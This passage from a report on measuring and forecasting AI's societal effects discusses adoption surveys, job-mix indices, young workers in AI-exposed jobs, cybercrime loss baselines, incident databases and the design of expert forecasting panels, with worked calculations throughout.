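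That factor of 1.7 is a guess, because it attributes the whole jump from 10% to 17.3% to the wording. The standard way to find the factor is to ask both questions for a while, each to a random half of the sample. The Census Bureau didn't do this, and there is also a gap between the two series. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, the bureau collected no data during the federal government shutdown from 1 October to 13 November 2025. If adoption kept rising through the gap, the true factor is closer to 1.6.

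The old series alone also shows a possible acceleration. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fits two connected straight lines to it and finds that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around 25 August 2024. Poleg calls the result exploratory because the fitting procedure searched for the date that worked best. The bureau had also switched to a new sample of businesses on 12 August. That switch would be more likely to cause a single jump than a lasting change of slope, but the close timing is a reason for caution.

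The national share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how many people work with it, because a corner shop counts as much as a multinational. In spring 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. The share was about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. Since December, AI use had risen significantly only among firms with 20 or more employees. The higher use among large firms helps explain why nearly half of workers use AI when only a fifth of firms do. Some employees also use chatbots without telling anyone.

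### Changes in the mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for AI's effect on jobs in the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. Its researchers reason that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, workers would be leaving some occupations and the mix would change unusually fast. They measure the change with a dissimilarity index, which in its standard form is

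D = ½ · Σ |sᵢ(t) − sᵢ(0)|

where sᵢ(0) is occupation i's share of all workers in the starting month and sᵢ(t) its share t months later. Suppose three occupations have 50%, 30% and 20% of workers at the start, and 46%, 31% and 23% later. The changes of 4, 1 and 3 points add up to 8, so D is 4%. This is the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the original mix.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* compares D for the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch with D for similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix of jobs has changed slightly faster this time, but it was already changing faster before ChatGPT appeared, so AI may not be the main cause. The paper also finds no upward trend in the share of unemployed people who came from jobs that AI could do.

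The index adds up changes from every cause, including any pandemic disruption that remained in late 2022. Survey noise also raises it, because the formula ignores the sign of each change and so random errors can't cancel out. It can also miss serious changes in small groups. If young workers in the most affected jobs were 3% of the workforce and a fifth of them left it, D would rise by only about 0.6 points. The researchers accept this, and compare their method to a detector that would notice a house on fire but might miss a small fire on the stove. Friedman objects that official job categories can't show changes in what people do within a job, and the index can't detect those changes.

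Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Budget Lab still found "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level". Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, a weaker source, describes similar results in the latest analysis. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that the unemployment rate has risen slightly less since 2022 among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed fifth (0.85 points). As with electricity, though, small early effects are weak evidence about later years.

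Employment looks worse in narrower lists of occupations, but the result is sensitive to which occupations are included. Boesler's *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* reports on 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had identified as likely to be affected by AI. Their combined employment fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with health care, the fall was 1.6%, eight times as large. There may be a good reason to leave out a growing occupation after seeing the results, but the same argument would justify removing occupations that are shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI.

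### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of a change is for people early in their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees. They rank occupations by how many of the tasks involved a language model could speed up or do, divide the occupations into five equal groups, and compare the two most exposed groups with the other three.

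Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The headline gap follows from these two figures:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This is a relative gap, not a 19% fall in employment. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace work rather than to help with it.

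This series also has a break. Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13% and then 16%, from a regression that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. The new figure of 19% is a plain comparison without that adjustment. By the new measure, the gap widened by four points in eleven months, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Comparing the original 13% with the new 19% would overstate the widening as six points in a year.

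Whether AI caused the gap depends on what would have happened to the two groups without AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists pointed to interest rates instead, presumably because higher rates hurt firms that employ many people in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

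Lambert and Schindler (2026) suggest remote work as an explanation. Most work at a computer is easy to do from home and also highly exposed to AI. If employers hire fewer beginners for remote jobs, perhaps because training them from a distance is hard, fewer young people would get jobs in exposed occupations even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work, using occupation-level data from Lambert and Schindler, and still found the gap. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because remote work and AI exposure so often occur in the same jobs.

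Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the gap shrinks when the comparison is between occupations with similar levels of education. Either something else is hurting educated young workers, or AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect. The data aren't enough to tell which is true. Exposed and less exposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. ADP's sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

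The best argument for an AI effect is that experienced workers were spared. Interest rates and remote work should affect 45-year-old programmers at least somewhat, as well as 23-year-old ones. But firms that have overhired often cut entry-level hiring first, so a downturn confined to occupations exposed to AI could produce the same pattern.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, provides a partly separate check by grouping new graduates by college major instead of occupation. For those with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Grouping by major still counts a computer science graduate as exposed if they can't find a programming job and work in a shop, which grouping by occupation would miss. Many of these students also chose their major before ChatGPT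 existed, so it couldn't have influenced their choice. But the results could still have other explanations, such as a slump in technology hiring, which would affect the same majors.

The 19% gap has no historical benchmark. The payroll sample starts in 2021, or 2018 in an extended version, so it can't show how young workers in the most affected jobs fared when computers or the internet arrived. The occupational mix can be compared with those earlier periods, but it could easily miss a change of this size.

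### Coding activity and released software

A technology can change how people work without changing how much they finish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that AI has increased coding activity far more than the amount of software that developers release. Besides writing code, someone has to decide what to build, review the code and test it.

Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time spent on a project and AI makes it three times as fast. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4 / 3 = 0.73 times as long as before, so the same team can release about 36% more software. Code written per hour of coding, however, would rise by 200%. A forecaster who used that increase as the historical growth rate for software output would overestimate growth more than fivefold.

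Some of the difference may be temporary, if developers are working on projects they haven't released yet, or permanent, if AI encourages people to write code that nobody needs. The time savings that workers report in surveys may not increase output either, because an employee who saves two hours a week may spend them on longer breaks instead of other work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) extends their earlier survey to how workers use AI in their jobs, but it still measures inputs to production rather than output.

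### A baseline for cybercrime

Measuring harm requires an estimate of how much there was before AI. For cybercrime, published figures run from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 estimates, of which they took seven directly from the sources and derived 20 themselves from other data. In principle the total is the sum, over all types of crime, of

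number of potential victims × share victimised in a year × average loss

Most estimates get at least one of these terms wrong. The FBI's complaint centre recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, but most victims never complain, and only about 15% of that year's complaints gave an address outside the United States. If 10% of US losses are reported to the FBI, and losses elsewhere are in proportion to economic output, the world total is 16.6 × 10 × 3.8 (the ratio of world to US output), or about $630 billion. If 90% are reported, the total is $70 billion. People who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain, so the higher figure may well be too high.

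Economic models have done worse. Three models from the US research institute RAND gave $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two calculate what attackers could destroy, without considering how likely an attack is, and the second counts every asset as vulnerable, even cornfields. The third, whose result would be 22% of the world's output, assumes that whole industries lose as much as the victims of about 900 unusually costly incidents. RAND didn't intend any of the three as an estimate of actual losses.

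Lukosiute and colleagues therefore combined three other sources.

| Component | Source | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and institutions | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, 2025 | $726 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 | $176 billion |
| Individuals | Survey of about 10,000 US adults, 2020 | $49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 | $207 billion |
| Defence | Market estimates of security spending | Half of about $200 billion | $100 billion |

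The $726 is the average cost per UK business of its worst incident of the year. It comes from a survey in which 43% of businesses had a breach or attack, and 16% of those suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money, at an average cost of £8,260. The factor of 3 allows for lesser incidents, 1.4 million is the number of UK businesses with employees, 1.8 adds the public sector, and 32 scales from the UK economy to the world's. For individuals, $49 is the average yearly loss per adult from six types of crime, 1.25 adjusts for inflation, and 0.30 is the share of all cybercrime that those six types represent. The last two factors are the US adult population and the ratio used to scale from the US economy to the world's.

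After rounding, this gives $200 billion each for businesses and individuals and about $500 billion in total, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The three sources are independent, but each covers a different part of the total, so they can't be used to check one another, and an error in any of them changes the total by the same amount.

The estimate depends heavily on two of the factors. The first, 3, is a judgement between two extremes. If the worst incident were the only costly one, the business figure would be $59 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on an average victim were as bad as the worst, it would be nearly $1.2 trillion. The second, 0.30, is the six types' share of FBI complaints in 2019. By 2024 their share had fallen to 14%, as investment fraud and cryptocurrency scams grew. Dividing by 0.14 instead gives $444 billion for individuals and about $720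 billion overall, which is still inside the interval.

Other estimates are just as hard to reconcile. UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from a United Nations crime research institute, cites $442 billion a year for scams alone. An economist at the US standards agency NIST used a 2005 survey to estimate losses in the United States alone at between $168 billion and $770 billion. CSIS's *Net Losses*, an earlier report by a Washington think tank, put global losses at more than $400 billion. That figure and the new $500 billion estimate come from different methods, so the small gap between them is not evidence that cybercrime has hardly grown.

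The best-known growth rate for cybercrime costs, 15% a year, is an assumption, so it can't serve as evidence of past growth. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) gives a cost of $10.5 trillion for 2025, which the company reached by "compounding upward" from $6 trillion in 2021 at that rate.

A 20% rise from $500 billion would add $100 billion of harm a year, but it would be undetectable in a total with a tenfold range. Repeating the same survey every year would cancel out errors that stay constant, but the mix of crimes is changing too quickly for this to be enough. A yearly survey of the same six types would have missed much of the growth since 2019. The UK cost data also include fewer than 80 large businesses, so one very large victim could move the average by more than the effect being measured. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues,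 2026) therefore uses the $500 billion only as an order of magnitude, and the FBI's $16.6 billion as a lower bound.

### Counting AI incidents

AI incident databases take the opposite approach. Their editors collect individual cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, such as a fatal crash or a fraud that used a cloned voice, mostly from news reports. Each entry involves AI by definition, so nobody has to separate AI's share from a larger total. The difficulty is that the number of entries depends on attention as well as harm:

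recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that someone reports and editors include

If actual incidents rise by 10% in a year and the share that reaches the database rises by half, the database's count goes up by 65%. Journalists have written far more about AI since ChatGPT came out, so the reported share has probably changed a lot. The share can also fall when a type of incident becomes too common to be news. Even a complete count would need to be compared with how many people use AI. If the number of users grew by 40% in the same year that incidents rose by 10%, incidents per user would have fallen by about a fifth.

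Layoff counts have a similar weakness. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reports that a firm tracking layoff announcements linked 17,375 US job cuts to AI in the first nine months of 2025. The figure depends on the reasons employers give. A company may blame AI rather than weak sales, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity, and how often companies do either can change from year to year.

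Editors of incident databases could make their counts more comparable by searching the same newspapers with the same rules every year and recording how severe each case was. Until someone has done that for several years, the databases are better for learning what kinds of harm occur than for measuring how fast harm is growing.

### Attributing a change to AI

To attribute a change to AI, we need an estimate of what would have happened without it. Adoption surveys, the occupational mix and total cybercrime losses don't provide one. The historical comparison can show whether a change is unusually large, but not what caused it. Incident databases can be used to link individual cases to AI, but not to attribute a trend to it. Comparing more exposed jobs or majors with less exposed ones does provide an estimate, because the less exposed group approximates a world without AI. But that estimate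 is accurate only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

Exposure is also a rough stand-in for use. The Yale researchers compared exposure ratings with data on what people use the chatbot Claude for, and found little correlation. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also mislead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that firms choose whether to adopt, so a growing firm may both adopt AI and hire more people. Some firms also change their hiring before they adopt, and non-adopters may lose business to adopters, which would leave no unaffected group to compare with.

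Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when people choose whether to use a tool. If a company gives an AI tool to half of its staff by lottery, any difference in output between the two halves is due to the tool or to chance. Such a trial can measure the effect on a task or a team, but not on total employment, which also depends on prices, demand and new firms.

Nobody can run a trial like that on criminals. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking instead for more direct traces, such as AI-generated code in malicious software, discussions of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the number of people working in fraud operations. No single trace measures damage in dollars, so they propose a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists who would weigh the traces together and judge whether AI had raised the damage from a given type of crime by, say, 20%.

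## Expert panels that choose and check indicators

The panel that Lukosiute and colleagues propose for cybercrime would have to suggest indicators, check that each record measures what it is supposed to measure, and judge whether each indicator is relevant to the forecasting target. These jobs require different knowledge. Anyone who follows a field closely can suggest an indicator, but checking a record takes someone who knows the material, such as a mathematician who can tell whether an answer key is right. Judging relevance takes someone who knows the target. For example, an investigator of real computer break-ins may never have run a test suite, but can say whether a model that solves hacking puzzles would be much use to a criminal.

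An indicator can pass the check and still be irrelevant. Correcting FrontierMath's answer key made its scores more accurate but didn't show whether a model that solves the problems can do a mathematician's job.

### The 2020 Delphi study

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a Delphi study to draw up a research agenda for AI forecasting. They asked experts what forecasters should work on and how, not when particular advances would come.

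They invited 32 people, nearly all with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part: five from universities, four from industry, four from nonprofits and two from governments. Participants first answered four open questions: whether AI forecasting could be a well-defined research topic, which questions researchers should prioritise, which methods they should use, and what they were neglecting. Four facilitators merged duplicate answers, grouped the rest and sent back a summary for anonymous discussion, which drew only two minor comments. Finally, 12 of the 15 scored the questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility, and many used the option to skip items.

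| Question or method | Importance | Feasibility | People who scored importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 | 8 |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision-makers | 4.54 | 3.34 | 8 |
| Hybrid methods (statistics and judgement) | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Identifying clear forecasting targets | 4.29 | 3.67 | 7 |
| Which performance metrics are relevant | 4.26 | 3.54 | 7 |
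| How to assess the quality of a metric's signal | 4.20 | 3.44 | 9 |
| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 | 2.13 | 9 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 4.29 | 7 |
| Expert elicitation | 3.38 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 | 8 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 | 8 |

The average importance score was 3.83 for questions and 3.64 for methods. The panel rated extending trends favourably and combining trends with judgement higher still, but it rated expert elicitation on its own below average. Expert adjustment, in which specialists correct a statistical forecast, scored 3.80 for importance and 4.60 for feasibility, the highest feasibility of any method. The panel gave the question "What are the most useful indicators?" 4.10 for importance but did not choose any indicators itself, leaving that to others.

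With so few scores, most of the ranking is uncertain. The six scores for hybrid methods have a standard deviation of 0.83, so the standard error of their average is 0.83 / √6 = 0.34. For extrapolation it is 0.27. The gap between the two methods is 0.45 points, with a standard error of

√(0.34² + 0.27²) = 0.43

which is almost as large as the gap itself. The gap between hybrid methods and expert elicitation (1.14 points, standard error 0.52) is more likely to be real, but these are two of 29 methods, and some large gaps will appear by chance among so many. One person can also change the order. If one of the five who scored expert elicitation had given it two points more, its average would have been 3.78, above the Delphi method's. Even the number of scores is unclear in places: the paper gives six, five and two in different passages for hybrid methods.

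Some of the gaps in the study are larger than these differences. Because of a transcription error, nobody scored the question "What are the most important forecasting targets?" Only two people scored item response theory, and both gave it 3. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a formula from this family of models, so the panel's lack of interest was a poor guide to what later proved useful. Wording also affected the scores. Developing a discipline like psychometrics for AI tied for the lowest score of any question (3.00), but much the same idea, described as combining results into metrics for comparison with humans, was among the highest-rated methods (4.20).

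All 17 people who didn't take part had published on the topic, but five of the 15 participants hadn't. Those five had all helped to develop forecasting platforms such as prediction markets. The panel still put prediction markets and forecasting tournaments near the bottom, so self-interest doesn't seem to have driven the scores.

A panel this small is most useful for proposing ideas, because only one person needs to think of a good suggestion. It can also separate broadly popular ideas from unpopular ones, but it can't establish that the third item on a list deserves more money than the eighth.

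### How far a field has come in 20 years

Many parts of AI have no test scores going back decades, but researchers who have worked in them that long can estimate past progress. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson began asking such researchers in 2012 how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in the previous 20 years. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and guessed 5% to 10% for probability, his own area. A few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed.

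Hanson kept asking at conferences and workshops until 2017. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20% for language processing. Aaron Dollar estimated less than 1% for robotic grasping, though he had noticed acceleration. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, an early tally, found only one respondent who had noticed acceleration. Hanson asked about each field as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because researchers might otherwise redefine a field around whatever had worked and so overstate its progress.

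If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in n years, and continues at the same average pace, then

years remaining = n / f − n

A 5% answer means 20 / 0.05 − 20 = 380 more years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied this calculation to Hanson's answers and found a median of 372 years from 2020, which matches a 5% answer given in 2012. It also applied the calculation to a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, who had estimated their subfield's progress since they started working in it, and found a median a tenth as long.

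| Respondents | Answers | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 |

The length of a researcher's career matters so much partly because it sets the period over which they measure progress. Suppose a field covered 10% of the distance in 15 years and another 10% in the next five. A researcher who saw all 20 years would report 20% progress, which implies 80 more years at that pace. One who arrived five years ago would report that the field covered 10 of the remaining 90 points, or 11%, which implies 40 more years. Both describe the same history correctly. If the recent pace lasts, the newcomer's estimate is better, and 67% of respondents in 2016 thought progress was speeding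 up. But newcomers may also overrate recent work because they know less about what came before.

Experience doesn't explain the whole gap. Hanson's experts worked in some areas that the 2016 survey didn't cover, such as analogical reasoning. Eight answers are also too few to show what veterans in general think.

The bigger weakness is that estimating the share of the distance a field has covered requires knowing how far away human level is, and researchers in neighbouring fields disagree about that. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz both told Hanson that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) had passed human level 20 years before, but Francesca Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, put the share at 10%. For language, Cardie's 20% in 2013 implies 80 more years and Kautz's 10% in 2016 implies 180. Language models have since improved much faster than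 either figure suggests. The share can also fall without any change in the technology, if researchers discover that the remaining problems are harder than they thought.

### What past progress depended on

In its surveys of researchers, AI Impacts also asks how past progress would have changed with less hardware or less data. The answers can help a forecaster decide which historical record to extrapolate. If researchers think that slower growth in computing would have prevented most of the field's progress, the forecaster should give more weight to records of training compute than to counts of papers.

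The answers can add up to more than 100%, so they should not be read as shares of a total. In the SAT-solving experiment described earlier, new solvers and new hardware together added 138 solved problems. Without the new hardware, 97 of them would have been lost, and without the new solvers, 111. An expert who knew these results could correctly say that 70% of the progress depended on hardware and 80% on software. These figures add up to 150% because much of the gain needed both, so scaling them down to 100% would understate how much depended on each.

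The answers also depend on what respondents think people would have done instead. With less hardware, researchers might have put more effort into efficient methods, and a respondent who allows for this will report a smaller loss. No experiment can show how the past decade would have gone with half the chips. The closest check is to compare the answers with experiments that remove one innovation at a time, but those cover only small models.

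### Scales with described levels

One way to fix a vague unit is to describe each point on the scale. In the OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025), experts rate AI against levels defined in writing instead of estimating what share of an unknown distance it has covered. Two experts who disagree can then point to the sentence they read differently. Experts can also apply the same descriptions years later to see whether AI has moved up a level.

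The levels on such a scale are ordered, but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. If AI took two years to go from level 2 to level 3, we can infer little about how long it will take to reach level 4, which may require much more progress. A historical rate in "levels per year" would therefore be much less informative than one in Elo points or minutes of human work. It is also hard to place a system that meets most of a level's description but fails one part. A rule that requires every part will give a lower level than one that takes the best overall match, so a panel needs to choose one rule and use it consistently.

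### Conditional trees

A panel can also judge relevance by starting with the forecast and asking which earlier events would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters, uses conditional trees for this. A tree links early events to a later outcome and ranks them by how much each would change the forecast of that outcome.

Suppose an expert gives some outcome in 2050 a 20% chance. Event A, which could happen by 2030, has a 50% chance. If it happens, the expert would raise the forecast to 30%, and if it doesn't, lower it to 10%. The forecast will move by 10 points either way. Event B is more dramatic but has only a 2% chance. If it happens, the forecast jumps to 60%, and if it doesn't, it falls slightly, to 19.2%. The expected movement is then

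0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 1.6 points

On this simple measure, A is about six times as informative as B. A forecaster with limited time should track A, even though B would make bigger news.

The numbers also show whether an expert's beliefs are consistent. The two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each condition, must average to the original forecast, as A's do (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%). An expert who gives 30% and 20% for the same event has contradicted the original 20%, because those forecasts average to 25%, and can correct one of the numbers before anyone uses them.

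The ranking reflects the experts' beliefs, which may be wrong. If everyone on the panel wrongly thinks that test scores predict economic effects, test scores will rank high. The method is more informative when experts disagree about what an event would mean. If one expert would raise the forecast after the event and another would lower it, they have a specific point to argue about, and people can watch for the event to settle it.

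In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that forecasters also ask how a forecast would differ under different investments or policies. They point out that officials can't tell from a 20% forecast whether anything they could do would change that probability.

### From test scores to risk

The most direct way to link an indicator to a target is to have experts supply the numbers. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for cybercrime. In their scenario, a criminal group tricks an employee of a large company with a targeted email, installs malicious software (malware), and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The yearly damage is the product of six quantities:

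number of groups × attempts per group × chance of getting in × chance that the malware works × chance of reaching the goal × damage per attack

The experts estimated only the fourth, the chance that the group creates and deploys working malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that chance at 25% for a group without help from a language model.

The test suite was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts to estimate the group's chance of success with help from a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

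Each puzzle took 15 minutes. The experts read about it and wrote down a first estimate (7.5 minutes), discussed their estimates in one of two groups (5 minutes), and gave a final estimate (2.5 minutes). Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two of these couldn't attend and two left halfway through. The team also dropped the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question, which left estimates from five people for the harder puzzles.

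On average, the experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They estimated 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. If the other five quantities stayed the same, the models of the time would multiply the expected damage by 1.2 to 1.4, and the more capable model would multiply it by 1.6 to 2.6. The other quantities would probably change too, since a model that can write malware can also write the phishing email that the group uses to gain access.

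Much of the width of these ranges came from a disagreement between the two groups. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard technical problems. Group B thought puzzle scores were weak evidence about real malware development, which is messier than a single tidy puzzle. For a model that could solve the 42-minute puzzle, the final estimates averaged 41.5% in group A and 28% in group B. More puzzles wouldn't settle this, because both groups accepted the scores and disagreed about their relevance. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring the real task more directly, for example with trials in which some people have a model's help and others don't.

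The experts also questioned the difficulty scale. One lowered their estimate from 45% for the 42-minute puzzle to 40% for the 123-minute one, because the longer puzzle seemed more tedious than creative. Several said they felt drawn to raise their estimates with each puzzle simply because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. The order may therefore explain part of the rise in their estimates. A later study could test this by shuffling the puzzles.

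### How to run a panel

The individual estimates from this workshop show the effects of independent first answers and feedback. For the easiest puzzle, seven experts first gave 25%, 25.5%, 27%, 28%, 30%, 35% and 75%. After the discussion, the expert who had said 75% gave 30%, and all the estimates were between 25.5% and 30%. The average fell from 35% to 28%, while the median stayed at 28%. The feedback seems to have corrected a misreading, and using the median would have limited its effect even without feedback.

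Feedback can also make people agree because of social pressure. For the 244-minute puzzle, three members of group A first gave estimates of 40%, 55% and 60%. After five minutes of discussion, they gave 55%, 60% and 60%. The lowest estimate may have risen because of a good argument or because of pressure to conform. Anyone who saw only group A's final answers would have thought that experts largely agreed. A panel should therefore publish its first answers next to its final ones. Running two separate groups, as this team did, also shows how much the answers depend on who is in the group.

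Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) developed the pilot into a fuller procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The new procedure keeps the order of steps (separate estimates, discussion, revised estimates, aggregation) but fixes several problems in the pilot. The pilot's experts didn't know whether the model could solve a puzzle once or every time, so the instructions now specify that it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts also work in their own time over a longer period, which gives them more than a few minutes for discussion.

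For each quantity, experts now give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between them. The stated confidence makes ranges comparable. If two experts both say "30% to 50%", but one is 60% sure and the other 90%, whoever combines the answers should widen the first expert's range. The organisers also provide calibration exercises, and skilled forecasters who question the experts' reasoning. Computer simulations then draw values from all the ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses instead of one figure.

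Choosing the experts needs as much care as writing the questions, because people who know a risk well may know little about AI, and vice versa. For the pilot, Murray and colleagues looked for people who knew both cybersecurity and AI, and they divided participants from the same organisation between the two groups. They kept the groups small because some people's views tend to get lost in groups of more than five.

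A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. It may contain dozens of quantities, each of which needs estimates for about five levels of AI capability. To save effort, the organisers leave out quantities that AI can hardly change, such as probabilities already above 85%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise newcomers to forecasting research not to approach AI experts, because there are few of them and a badly run study may put them off taking part in the next one.

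Murray and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the experts with a language model that plays five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates closely followed those of one of the two human groups. For two test suites that measure similar skills, its estimates of how much an AI model helps attackers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the method is consistent but doesn't show that it is accurate. Because one model plays all five specialists, they may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

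### The case against experts

Human experts can share mistakes too. Averaging many opinions removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone makes. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of s, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n experts has an error with a standard deviation of

s · √(r + (1 − r) / n)

Suppose experts are typically off by ten years. If their errors are unrelated, the average of 100 experts is typically off by one year. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically off by 5.5 years, which makes it about as accurate as the average of three independent experts. A panel of 12 with the same correlation does almost as well, with an error of six years. Beyond a dozen or so people, recruiting someone who thinks differently helps more than recruiting more people who think alike.

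Sarma and colleagues also recommend a broader mix of experts. They find that AI forecasting draws on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and would add historians of technology, cognitive scientists and econometricians. They think it a good sign that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people behind all three follow the same news and read each other's forecasts. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which researchers directed, checked and revised, so its summaries of other work need some care.

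Experts sometimes start from different assumptions, and discussion doesn't always lead them to agree. In one forecasting tournament, specialists and skilled generalists still disagreed strongly about the risks of AI after months of structured debate. In a 2025 survey of an expert panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Reporting only the median would hide this split. Sarma and colleagues want panels to report whether such disagreements concern facts, theories or values, since new data can resolve only some of them.

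Self-interest is harder to measure because it can bias answers in either direction. People who choose a career in AI may be more optimistic about it than others. A company's staff may gain from making progress look fast to investors or safe to regulators. A researcher applying for a grant may want to show that the field has come far, but also that much remains to be done. Many of the people who know the systems best have a stake in the answers, so instead of excluding them, a panel can publish its members' affiliations, report the answers of company staff and outsiders separately, and put someone independent in charge. If the two groups give similar answers, self-interest probably matters little.

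Experts also lack a record of success at predicting advanced AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock is known for books criticising expert judgement, but he has since said that expert opinion has value for forecasting AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that this is only one expert's view.

The best-documented objection is that experts' answers depend on how a question is framed. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked some researchers when AI would be able to do several specific jobs and then all human occupations. It asked others when AI would be able to do all tasks ("high-level machine intelligence"). The first group gave much later dates, although occupations are presumably made up of tasks. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this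 69-year gap to the time employers need to adopt the technology. But if respondents were thinking only of what machines could do, the two answers contradict each other.

The way a question is asked can change experts' estimates even when the definition stays the same. An organiser can ask for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, or name a year and ask for the chance. Sarma and colleagues write that framing can shift estimates by ten to 15 years within the same definition, though they don't say which comparison gave them that range. That is about as large as the best-known recent change in expert opinion, when the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Someone comparing two surveys with different wording could therefore find a change of that size when no expert had changed their mind, or miss a real one.

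If the wording stays the same, the effect should mostly cancel out. But a different group of people may answer the second time, and the 2023 survey had about four times as many participants as the one before. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) avoided this problem by resurveying people who had answered three years earlier and matching 49 of them to their old answers. When the same person answers the same question twice, a change in their answer can't be explained by the wording or by who was surveyed.

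## How forecasts built on past trends turned out

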